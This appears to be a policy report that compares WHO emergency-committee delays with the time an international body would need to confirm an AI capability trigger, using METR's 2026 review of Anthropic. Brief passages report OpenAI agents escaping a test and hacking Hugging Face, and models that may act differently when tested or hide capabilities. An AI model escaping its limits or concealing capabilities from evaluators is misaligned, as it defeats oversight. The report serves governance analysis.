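| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 Jun 2022 | 2 | 23 Jul 2022 | 47 | 30 | 77 |
| Mpox | 23 Nov 2023 | 14 Aug 2024 | 1 | 14 Aug 2024 | 265 | 0 | 265 |
| Ebola, DRC and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 | 17 May 2026 | 14 | -2 | 12 |

### How firm the dates are

The meeting and declaration dates are reliable. WHO's *Statements*, a dated list, puts the West African Ebola announcement on 8 August 2014, a day after the committee finished. WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee* and *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* confirm the dates for the two mpox emergencies. The only conflict is over whether the 2026 Ebola date is 16 or 17 May. That would shift the case by a day but would not affect any median below.

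The starting dates are less certain, and polio has no clear one, because WHO had been running an eradication campaign for decades and was constantly receiving reports of the virus. According to CIDRAP's *International polio spread triggers WHO emergency declaration*, the committee met to discuss an increase in international spread that began around May 2013, which would give a convening lag of 11 or 12 months. But the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *WHO convenes International Health Regulations Emergency Committee on polio* (2014) also points to new importations between January and April 2014, usually the low season. Counting from January would cut the lag to three or four months. Polio is therefore included only in the statistics for deliberation time.

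The United States first reported H1N1 cases on 18 April, according to *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*. The Zika date is approximate. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) puts the first meeting two months after WHO and its office for the Americas issued an alert about neurological disorders in areas with Zika. That alert is a better starting point than the first spread of the virus, because the committee's concern was the disorders and their possible link to Zika. The virus had been spreading for longer, and 25 countries in the Americas had reported it by the time the committee met.

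The 2024 mpox case affects the results most, because the time from first alert to convening the committee ranges from 21 to 265 days, depending on which alert is counted as the first.

### Medians, and why the mean misleads

Sorted from shortest to longest, the intervals are:

```
deliberation time    -2   0   0   0   2   7   8   30   273    median 2
convening lag         7  14  22  47  62  77  136  265         median 54.5
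confirmation time     7  12  30  62  77  138 265  350         median 69.5
```

The mean deliberation time is 35 days, longer than eight of the nine deliberations took. The 2018 to 2019 Ebola outbreak accounts for 273 of the 318 total days, and without it the mean falls to under six days. None of the nine took about five weeks, so the mean is a poor guide to the typical time a committee needs.

The median confirmation time is only slightly more robust. It would fall from about 70 days to 46 if the count for the 2024 mpox emergency started at Rwanda's notification in July, and rise to 77 if polio were included with any starting date before mid-February 2014.

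The median deliberation time of two days also hides something. Eight of the nine committees met before the declaration, and their deliberation times depend heavily on the advice they gave at the first meeting:

| Advice at the first meeting | Cases | Deliberation times in days |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | H1N1, polio, Ebola 2014, Zika, mpox 2024 | 0, 7, 2, 0, 0 |
| Against | Ebola 2019, COVID-19, mpox 2022 | 273, 8, 30 |

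The committee was not responsible for most of even the longest delay in the first row. It met about polio for four hours on 28 April and five and a half hours on 29 April (WHO, 2014). Director-General Margaret Chan then took another six days to declare an emergency.

A committee that is convinced at the outset adds almost nothing to the wait, but one that isn't can add anywhere from a week to most of a year. The three cases in eight where the committee first refused are more useful for planning than the median. They also matter more than their number suggests if the danger is growing, because one nine-month delay can then do more harm than several short ones combined.

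### Three refusals: Ebola in 2018 and 2019

The DRC declared an Ebola outbreak in its eastern provinces on 1 August 2018. The committee advised against declaring an international emergency in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019, then advised in favour on 17 July 2019.

```
first to second meeting     17 October to 12 April    177 days
second to third meeting     12 April to 14 June        63 days
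third to fourth meeting     14 June to 17 July         33 days
```

At the first two meetings, the committee saw a high risk of spread within the region but thought the virus was unlikely to spread beyond bordering countries. That was a strange reason to refuse a declaration, because the treaty's criterion for spread is only a risk to other states, which include bordering countries. Mullen and colleagues note that the committee never said whether the regional risk met the criterion.

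By June the virus had reached Uganda. The committee accepted that this was international spread, called the outbreak extraordinary and urged other countries to "step up funding and support". These points match the three parts of the definition, or very nearly. The committee still advised that the outbreak did not meet all the criteria, reasoning that formal recommendations would not improve the response, according to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, a study of committee statements in *BMC Public Health*. The members had also debated at length the possible unintended consequences of a declaration.

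The situation changed in July with the first confirmed case in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people that the committee described as a gateway to the rest of the country and the world. The case made further spread much more likely, so reacting to it was reasonable, although it was not itself international spread, which had already happened. The committee also wanted the world "to take notice", which, as the *BMC Public Health* study points out, is not one of the criteria either. The members now argued that a declaration would help the response, after arguing in June that it would not.

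If the committee had advised a declaration in June, when its own findings supported one, the deliberation time would still have been 240 days. Most of the delay came from the gap of almost six months after the first refusal, during which the Director-General could have recalled the committee at any time.

### Events that never led to a declaration

Committees also considered three events that never became emergencies:

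- **MERS**, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus that was then new. WHO received the first notification on 22 September 2012, and the committee first met 290 days later, on 9 July 2013. It asked for more information and agreed to meet again in eight days. It went on to meet ten times, the last on 2 September 2015, and never advised a declaration.
- **Yellow fever** in 2016. The committee first met about four months after Angola's cases were notified to WHO, and it met twice.
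- **Ebola in Équateur province**, in the DRC, in 2018. The committee met once and advised against a declaration, partly because the response was already "rapid and comprehensive".

Leaving these out biases the sample towards short waits, because an event enters the table only once somebody has said yes. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the clock was still running when observation stopped. A simple correction is to treat each of the three as longer than any wait in the table:

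| | Declared events only | With the three undeclared events |
|---|---|---|
| Median deliberation time | 2 days | 7.5 days |
| Median confirmation time | about 70 days | 138 days |

This correction probably overstates the delays. If an event was not an emergency, the committee was right to refuse a declaration and there was no delay. The Équateur refusal looks defensible on those grounds. MERS is harder to judge. The committee refused mainly because nobody had established human-to-human transmission and outbreaks seemed mostly confined to health facilities. But South Korea had 186 confirmed cases and 38 deaths in 2015, and at its final meeting the committee still thought countries were at significant risk of further outbreaks. The yellow fever refusal is the most puzzling, since the committee acknowledged both a risk of international spread and a need for more international support. The uncorrected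 and corrected figures are best treated as lower and upper bounds for the medians.

Other events never reached a committee. *The geography of waiting*, a paper on slow detection of Ebola in East Africa, describes a 2022 outbreak of a related virus in Uganda with 142 confirmed cases. It is not among the ten events that Dolea listed in 2023 as having gone to a committee. Nobody knows how many such outbreaks would have met the criteria, because no committee gave an opinion on them.

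### How consistently committees apply the criteria

Mullen and colleagues examined this question most directly. They collected all 66 committee statements on nine events, from H1N1 to the second COVID-19 meeting, and recorded which of the three parts of the treaty's definition each statement invoked. They found that committees often did not explain which parts an event had met, and that they read the same part differently from one event to the next:

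| Consideration | Counted towards an emergency | Did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Little is known about the virus | H1N1, Zika | MERS, COVID-19 |
| The Hajj pilgrimage is approaching | Polio | MERS |
| An international response is needed, even if one is already under way | H1N1, polio, Ebola 2014 | Ebola in Équateur |

The clearest example is the first Zika statement, in which the committee advised a declaration without mentioning international spread, the need for a coordinated response or an extraordinary event.

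The researchers acknowledge that their study is limited because they analysed what WHO published, not what the members discussed, and deliberately left out press conferences. A short statement that omits a criterion is weak evidence that the committee ignored it. One of the researchers, Lawrence Gostin, has also been a prominent critic of several of the decisions. Still, the contradiction over yellow fever and Ebola in 2019 does not depend on omissions, because it is in the committees' own words.

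The *BMC Public Health* study extended the work to 101 statements on ten events, up to November 2023. One researcher coded the statements by hand, without a preset list of themes, and the whole team agreed on the results. The study also found that the criteria were applied inconsistently. The two findings are not fully independent, because Mullen and colleagues had already read most of the same statements.

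The two studies do not always agree where they overlap. Mullen and colleagues record that the committee considered H1N1 extraordinary, while the later study finds no explicit mention of this in the declaration. The first study accepted implied criteria as well as stated ones, which may explain the difference. But the shortest H1N1 statement was only 217 words long, and since two teams can disagree about such short texts, the finer comparisons between committees deserve some caution.

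The later study found that WHO now explains its decisions more fully. The average statement grew from 1,020 words before COVID-19 to 2,992 afterwards, and the 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria clearly. That committee also had the second-longest deliberation time in the table. Better explanations may make decisions easier to check and trust, but there is no sign that they make decisions faster. Neither study tested whether inconsistency causes delay.

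### Where the time goes

In every case except Ebola in 2018 to 2019, more time passed before the first committee meeting than after it. (Polio has no exact lag, but any plausible one is much longer than seven days.) For the eight cases with a starting date, the totals are:

| | Before the first meeting | After it | Share before |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight cases | 630 days | 311 days | 67% |
| Without Ebola 2018 to 2019 | 553 days | 38 days | 94% |

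These shares also depend on the date used for mpox in 2024. If the count started from the July notification, they would be 55% and 89%. The convening lag makes up most of the time either way, but only narrowly if the July date is used and the long Ebola case is included.

Little of that lag comes from the work of assembling experts. In 2009 the first committee ever convened under the Regulations met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to call it, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. Four cases have dates good enough to separate the decision to call a meeting from the wait for the meeting itself:

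| | Alert to decision to convene | Decision to meeting |
|---|---|---|
| H1N1, 2009 | at least 5 days | at most 2 days |
| Mpox, 2022 | 38 days (to the announcement) | 9 days |
| Mpox, 2024 | 258 days | 7 days |
| Ebola, 2026 | 12 days | 2 days |

The largest part of the delay therefore comes before the Director-General decides to convene the experts. The studies of committee statements cannot explain this period, because a committee issues no statements until it has been convened.

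A comparison of H1N1, Ebola in West Africa and Zika in the *American Journal of Public Health* concluded that slow international mobilisation had caused more delay than poor surveillance. Hoffman, one of the researchers, said in York University's summary that all three declarations came within days of the first infections of US citizens. Such infections may be a necessary condition for a global response, according to the summary. Spread to more countries did not seem to speed up declarations. H1N1 had reached three countries when WHO declared an emergency, and Zika had reached 21.

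Three examples suggest this pattern but are too few to establish it, and later declarations contradict it. The United States had been reporting mpox cases for two months when Tedros declared the 2022 emergency. In 2024 he declared another mpox emergency before any country outside Africa had reported the new strain. The H1N1 example was never strong evidence, because the American cases were themselves the first alert.

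Maffioli (2020), in *How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*, offers a related explanation, that the world reacted faster to COVID-19 than to Ebola in 2014 because of China's importance to the global economy. The confirmation times, 30 days for COVID-19 and 138 for Ebola, are consistent with this. But the 2026 Ebola outbreak began in one of the poorest and least secure parts of the DRC, and WHO confirmed that emergency in 12 days. WHO may have moved faster than in 2014 because of lessons from that outbreak, familiarity with the disease, or a different Director-General. With so few cases, almost any causal explanation will fit two of them.

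### What nine cases cannot settle

The medians themselves are very uncertain. If the emergencies were independent draws from one stable process, the true median would lie between the second-smallest and second-largest observed values with a probability that depends only on the number of cases:

```
9 cases:  1 - 2 x (1 + 9) / 2^9  = 96%    deliberation time  0 to 30 days
8 cases:  1 - 2 x (1 + 8) / 2^8  = 93%    confirmation time  12 to 265 days
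```

These ranges are wide, but they should be wider still because the cases are not independent. Chan made the first four of the nine decisions and Tedros the other five, and some experts sat on several committees. The process also changed. In 2022 Tedros declared without the committee's agreement, and in 2026 he declared before it had met. One case is not enough to tell whether 2026 was the start of a faster routine or an exception for a well-understood virus and two cooperative governments.

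The sample also shows little trend over time. The two shortest confirmation times were for the first and last events, 17 years apart, and the two longest were for events that began in 2018 and 2023.

Outbreaks also begin before the first alert. In West Africa, the patient now thought to have been the first died on 28 December 2013, 85 days before WHO was notified, and in Uganda in 2022 detection took about six weeks. Including the time before the alert would lengthen every confirmation time, though investigators can often only estimate by how much.

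The dates also don't show how much of the delay was hesitation and how much was necessary work. Convening lag includes both the ten days before laboratories identified the virus in 2026 and the last two months before the 2024 mpox meeting, but calling the experts sooner could have shortened only the mpox delay.

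## What would differ if the trigger were an AI capability

An outbreak leaves evidence in hospitals and laboratories, often in several countries, while the company that built an unreleased AI model holds almost all the evidence about it. This difference would probably slow confirmation more than any other. Numerical thresholds and repeatable tests could make an AI trigger quicker to confirm than an epidemic, but only for a body that already had access to the model.

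| | Outbreak | AI trigger | Effect on confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices first | Doctors, laboratories, journalists | The developer's staff, until release | Longer |
| Who must report | Governments, within 24 hours | Developers, under a few regional laws | Longer |
| Who holds the evidence | The affected states | The developer | Longer |
| Can outsiders repeat the test? | Yes, with a sample | Yes after release; before it, only if the developer agrees | Shorter after release, longer before |
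| Criteria | One treaty definition without numbers | Each company's own, some with numbers | Shorter only if agreed in advance |
| Who loses | The affected country's trade and travel | The developer, its investors and its home country | Longer |

### Noticing and reporting

WHO heard about COVID-19 by three routes on one day, none of them a formal notification by China. Outsiders have no comparable ways to learn about a model that a company uses only internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration shows up only when the internal models are included. A developer could therefore cross a trigger based on the pace of progress without anyone outside being able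 to tell.

Some dangers do reach other people. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the British Parliament's science committee, described the incident in a letter to the government and asked what reporting requirements applied (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British policy.

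The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 computing operations in training, or of learning that it will. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Neither law clearly covers a company that finds its research speeding up, and neither requires reports to an international body.

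### Checking from inside the company

The best recent example of outside checking is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. An AI trigger might depend on a similar question, because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than regulators can respond.

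METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

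METR had unusually good access, but it checked Anthropic's measurements more than it repeated them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. In the 2026 Ebola outbreak, a second laboratory could correct the first one's false negatives because it had samples and a different test. An evaluator who sees only the developer's scores can find errors in the analysis but might miss errors in the original tests.

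The assessment also shows why outsiders need more than a company's public statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was not false. But anyone trying to confirm a trigger set at two would have wanted to read the private version.

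METR depended on the goodwill of Anthropic, the company it was judging, much as WHO depended on China's in January 2020. Midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that member's work. WHO's committees draw on a global roster of experts, but the pool of people who can assess an unreleased model is probably smaller and has closer ties to the AI industry.

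### How long the reviews took

METR published several other reviews of Anthropic's risk reporting in 2026. Where only the month of Anthropic's report is certain, the table gives a range.

| Subject | Counted from | METR publishes | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February (date of the report) | 12 March | 29 |
| Automated research, February report | February | 8 May | 69 to 96 |
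| Misalignment, August report | August | 20 October | 50 to 80 |
| Automated research, August report | August | 5 November | 66 to 96 |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | 12 August (METR starts work) | 5 November | 85 |

These figures measure elapsed time, which includes waiting, negotiation and other work. They also come from voluntary reviews without a deadline, so they show how long past reviews took rather than the minimum time a check would need.

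The fastest review covered only one report on one model, but Anthropic still revised the report while METR was reviewing it. METR received a new version on 3 March, 20 days after the date of the first, and published separate reviews of the two versions (METR, 2026).

The February risk report argued that models automating research posed a very low risk of catastrophe. METR (2026) again wrote two reviews. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and judged the report's evidence inadequate. It still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and experience since the model's release suggested that the model could not automate research in key fields. Public access to the model had let outsiders fill a gap in the developer's evidence.

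In the narrower October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They took at least seven weeks to publish the review.

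The two documents of 5 November give the closest parallel to confirmation time. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But they thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the time before METR's finding became public divides as follows:

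```
15 July to 12 August       models to start of METR's work     28 days
12 August to 29 October    METR's work at Anthropic           78 days
29 October to 5 November   end of work to publication          7 days

total  113 days
```

The 15 July date is only the cut-off date of Anthropic's report. The models could have crossed the threshold earlier, or may not have crossed it by then, and METR's aim was not just to confirm a crossing. It is still useful to compare when the evidence was gathered. WHO's committees need a median of two days because laboratories and governments collect most of the evidence before the first meeting. At Anthropic, gathering and interpreting the evidence took 11 weeks after the evaluators had started. Calling in evaluators sooner would therefore save less time than calling a WHO committee sooner, unless the evaluators already had continuous access to the company's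 data.

### What the public and Parliament could not see

Anthropic let METR publish METR's main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed what it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, but it made no redactions.

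Anthropic said that the withheld details could help other developers go faster. This is a better reason than a government usually has for hiding an outbreak. Publishing a virus's genetic sequence helps other countries test for it, but a published method for training better models could spread the acceleration that a trigger is meant to catch. That is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors and the public, but not from a confirming body, which could read it in confidence, as WHO does with much of what governments report.

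On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British Parliament's business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report and asked for the full version. A week later White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied that the company could not provide it. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Four weeks after METR published, a parliamentary committee in a country with close ties to Anthropic was still negotiating to see the evidence.

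A confirming body without a legal right to the evidence would have to negotiate for it in the same way, but a halt would depend on the outcome. If several governments had to agree to the result, each might want its own experts to see the underlying data, and a verdict that only METR could check would probably not satisfy them.

### A numerical threshold that still needed judgement

WHO's definition of an emergency contains no numbers, and committees have argued about its meaning since 2009. Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress does contain one. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it, the company must observe or expect two things:

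- Overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

METR's published estimates fall on both sides of two:

| Basis | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2; neither 1.3 nor 3 would have surprised it |
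| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| One indicator from Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |

The index combines scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Under a strict rule, the figure of 1.9 would mean that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, but given the confidence interval, it could easily have done so. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or other assumptions, and METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well.

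The verdict also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and if Anthropic's progress was unusually slow then, the later acceleration looks larger than it is. The phrase "before AI was contributing much" does not specify a date, so two competent teams could choose different baselines and reach different verdicts from the same scores. Members of METR's team disagreed about the factor of two.

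Confirming an AI trigger would also require judging how much of the acceleration AI caused, whereas WHO can declare an emergency without apportioning an epidemic's growth among its causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it called that judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Dropping the causal test would speed up confirmation but could halt a company whose acceleration came from good hiring.

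Within about a week, people looking at much the same case described it differently. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, 118 days after 15 July, the company said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The word "expect" in the criterion let Anthropic answer before the measurements were conclusive, much as the treaty lets a Director-General act on a risk of spread.

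Anthropic had also rewritten the threshold shortly before applying it. The version that Cotra quotes took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the change. A company may have good reasons to revise a criterion as it learns more, but an international trigger would need a definition that the developer could not change alone. Agreeing on one could take governments years, which would not count toward the time needed to confirm the trigger. If they left the definition vague to reach agreement sooner, they would have to argue about it during an emergency.

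### How AI could be faster

If the trigger were a fixed score on an agreed benchmark, and the confirming body had a working copy of both the model and the test, it could repeat the test in hours and plausibly decide within a day or two. It would not need to reach patients in a conflict zone or wait for an incubation period to pass. By comparison, WHO needed ten days from the first alert to laboratory confirmation of Ebola in May 2026.

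Software also leaves good records. METR could learn the date on which each internal model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Investigators of an epidemic can rarely date its start so exactly. Before training begins, a developer can work out when a model will pass a computing threshold, so it could give advance notice.

Running estimates are also possible. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Documentation for a later Haiku model put it at about 1.7. A body that received such figures regularly would see a threshold approaching and could prepare. An assessment repeated every month should also take much less than 11 weeks once the evaluators know the company's systems.

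These arguments are good for a trigger defined by a narrow capability but weaker for one defined by general progress. The pace of progress has to be measured over time, so even evaluators with perfect access would have to wait for new models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning its models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart or show how fast they are improving. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the relevant capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

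A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which a virus cannot do. Anthropic lists as limitations of its August assessment that such awareness may be more common than it believes and that its models may have stronger hidden capabilities. A high score is therefore firmer evidence than a low one. A body could quickly confirm that a model had passed a danger line, but would need much longer to prove that it had not. This difference matters most if a developer disputes an outsider's warning.

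The easiest thresholds to check can also miss the danger. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a trigger based on that growth would not have gone off.

### Who loses from a declaration

In a health emergency, the affected country mostly loses trade and travel, and it may receive money, vaccines and expert help in return. The DRC and Uganda agreed to a declaration within about two days in 2026. A binding halt would offer an AI developer nothing comparable. It could reduce the company's value just as it was trying to sell shares, and its home government might fear falling behind a rival country. The company and its government would both have reasons to dispute the measurement, ask for more tests or withhold data.

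Some incentives work against delay. Securities law requires a company selling shares to warn investors about serious risks, and Anthropic's statements on its threshold appeared in filings that carry these warnings. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to "pace the frontier" and later for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A developer that wants the whole industry to slow down might welcome confirmation if the halt bound its competitors too. If the halt bound only the company that crossed the threshold, that company would have a strong motive to hide the crossing, and its competitors would have a motive to report it.

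Few governments would need to agree, as with Ebola in 2026, because only a few countries host the leading developers. But these would include very powerful countries such as the United States and China, and a consultative body could hardly press them the way WHO can press a smaller state that needs its help.

### The bodies that exist in late 2026

None of the existing international AI bodies can declare an AI emergency.

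| Body | What it may do | Main limits for confirming a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess existing research and publish an annual summary report | No access to unreleased models; its reports may not prescribe policy |
| International network of AI safety and security institutes | Compare test methods and run joint tests | Voluntary; cannot compel access |
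| EU scientific panel of independent experts | Send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office | Cannot act itself; covers the EU only |

The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025 and appointed 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The panel is more like the body that summarises climate science for governments than an emergency committee. Its annual report could show that the world was approaching a dangerous capability, but a yearly schedule is far too slow for confirming that a particular threshold has been crossed.

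The network has more of the practical skills. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Commission but not China, launched it in November 2024. They have since renamed it to include measurement and evaluation. Its institutes could repeat one another's tests, as laboratories do with virus samples, if a developer gave them the model. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before their deployment, according to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the gaps in British policy include the lack of statutory powers for model access and of a power to stop.

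The EU panel comes closest to a trigger mechanism. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the legal conditions for posing systemic risk. It does not have to wait for an official to ask. Most of WHO's delay has come before the Director-General convenes the experts, so this power could remove much of the wait.

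After an alert, the Commission may demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. It has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. The Act says that the Commission "may" use them and sets no deadline for acting on an alert, so the delay could come from the officials instead of the experts. The Act also mainly governs models that companies place on the EU market. It is doubtful whether it covers a model that a company outside the EU uses only for its own research, which is the situation METR examined.

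In early December 2026, the British government said that its prime minister had called for international agreement on four "guardrails" and would put AI safety at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency. These plans for negotiation give no one the power to confirm a trigger.

### WHO as a model for AI

Few authors, if any, have explicitly proposed or rejected WHO's emergency system as a model for AI. Proposals for international AI institutions have more often drawn on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or the UN's climate science panel. The case for and against the comparison therefore rests mainly on the records of WHO's system and of AI.

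WHO has the advantage of a named official who can decide even when the committee is divided and the evidence is incomplete. METR's work produced a range of plausible values, and the team did not fully agree. More analysis might not have narrowed the range or resolved the disagreement, and somebody would still have had to decide whether "about twice" was enough. Without such an official, the developer decides, as Anthropic did on 10 November.

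The main objection to following WHO's example is that WHO has no inspectors with a right of entry and relies on affected states for evidence. This weakness is tolerable for outbreaks because patients cross borders and other countries can then test them. Thailand confirmed a COVID-19 case nine days before WHO's committee first met. An unreleased AI model may never leave its developer's computers, so an AI body that relied on voluntary disclosure, as WHO does, might have no second source of evidence. Nuclear inspection is a better precedent for obtaining the evidence, though WHO's procedure may be a reasonable one for deciding what to do with it.

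## An estimate for an AI trigger, with the arithmetic

An international body that already had the model and an agreed test would probably confirm an AI trigger about three weeks after the first alert. A body that had to arrange an outside assessment would probably need about three months. In either case, there is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that repeated deferrals would stretch the wait to ten months or more.

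These figures are this report's own calculation. The durations come from WHO's record and METR's recent work. The probabilities are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones, so the calculation also shows how changing them affects the result.

### The formula

```
confirmation time = convening lag
                  + (number of deferrals x gap between meetings)
                  + time to announce
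```

A deferral is a meeting that ends with advice against confirming, or with no agreement, and leads to another meeting. The time to announce runs from the last meeting to the declaration. The formula reproduces WHO's confirmation times, in days:

| | Convening lag | Deferrals × gap | Time to announce | Confirmation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2018 to 2019 | 77 | 3 × 91 | 0 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 22 | 1 × 8 | 0 | 30 |
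| Mpox, 2022 | 47 | 1 × 28 | 2 | 77 |
| Ebola, 2026 | 14 | 0 | -2 | 12 |

The 91 days in the first row are the average of three very unequal gaps. The time to announce is negative in the last row because the declaration came first.

The convening lag is the time someone takes to decide to call the experts plus the time the experts then take to meet. The first varied far more at WHO, so the estimate treats the two separately. It starts with the time taken by everything after the decision to act, for which WHO's record is a fairly good guide, then adds the time for gathering evidence.

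### Four ways the decision could go

| Outcome | Wait for first meeting | Deferrals × gap | Talks or announcement | Days from decision to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive acts first and the home government consents | none | none | 2 | 2 |
| The committee agrees at once | 7 | none | 2 | 9 |
| The committee defers once | 7 | 1 × 18 | 2 | 27 |
| The committee defers repeatedly | 7 | 3 × 91 | 2 | 282 |

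The "executive" here is whoever has the Director-General's role, and the home government is the government of the country where the developer is based. The two days in the first row are the time from laboratory confirmation to declaration in the 2026 Ebola emergency.

For the other rows, seven days is how long the 2024 mpox committee took to meet after Tedros decided to convene it. Two days to announce is roughly the average for the five emergencies in which the committee agreed at its first meeting. The 18-day gap is the midpoint between the lengths of the COVID-19 and 2022 mpox deferrals, and the last row uses the timing of the 2018 to 2019 Ebola outbreak.

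All four outcomes end in confirmation, so the averages below leave out any real crossing that the body never confirmed.

### What the probabilities change

The base case gives the executive-first route a 10% chance, immediate agreement 50%, one deferral 30% and repeated deferral 10%. These odds are close to WHO's record, in which one of nine emergencies took the executive-first route, five had immediate agreement, two had one deferral and one had repeated deferrals. The base case puts slightly more weight on a single deferral because a developer and its home government would have more to lose from confirmation than most countries lose from a health emergency.

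```
mean = 0.10 x 2 + 0.50 x 9 + 0.30 x 27 + 0.10 x 282
     = 0.2 + 4.5 + 8.1 + 28.2
     = 41 days
```

The median is only nine days, since the two fastest outcomes together have a 60% chance. The repeated deferral contributes 28 of the 41 days in the mean despite its one-in-ten chance. Changing the probabilities gives:

| Assumption | Executive first | Agrees at once | Defers once | Defers repeatedly | Median | Mean |
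|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 9 | 41 |
| WHO's actual frequencies | 11% | 56% | 22% | 11% | 9 | 43 |
| Home governments often consent | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 9 | 39 |
| Half the risk of repeated deferral | 10% | 50% | 35% | 5% | 9 | 28 |
| No repeated deferral | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | 9 | 16 |
| Bitter dispute | 0% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 27 | 98 |

Making the executive-first route four times as likely saves only two days on average, because the process it replaces would have taken only nine days. Halving the risk of repeated deferral saves 13 days. The executive-first route would save much more time if the executive used it when a committee would have been divided, but those are also the cases in which a home government is least likely to consent.

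The 282-day figure is the weakest number in the calculation because it comes from a single outbreak, and the mean depends heavily on it. Governments tolerated nine months of deferrals over Ebola, even though nobody doubted that the outbreak was dangerous. Anyone who thinks they would not tolerate the same delay over a dangerous AI system can use the row that excludes this figure.

### Adding the time to gather evidence

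METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a standard test that typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. They adjust its tools on a small set of practice tasks, then launch about 1,000 runs on a larger set. Those runs should take about a day, but the equipment breaks or the tasks need fixing, and several people must check suspicious runs for cheating.

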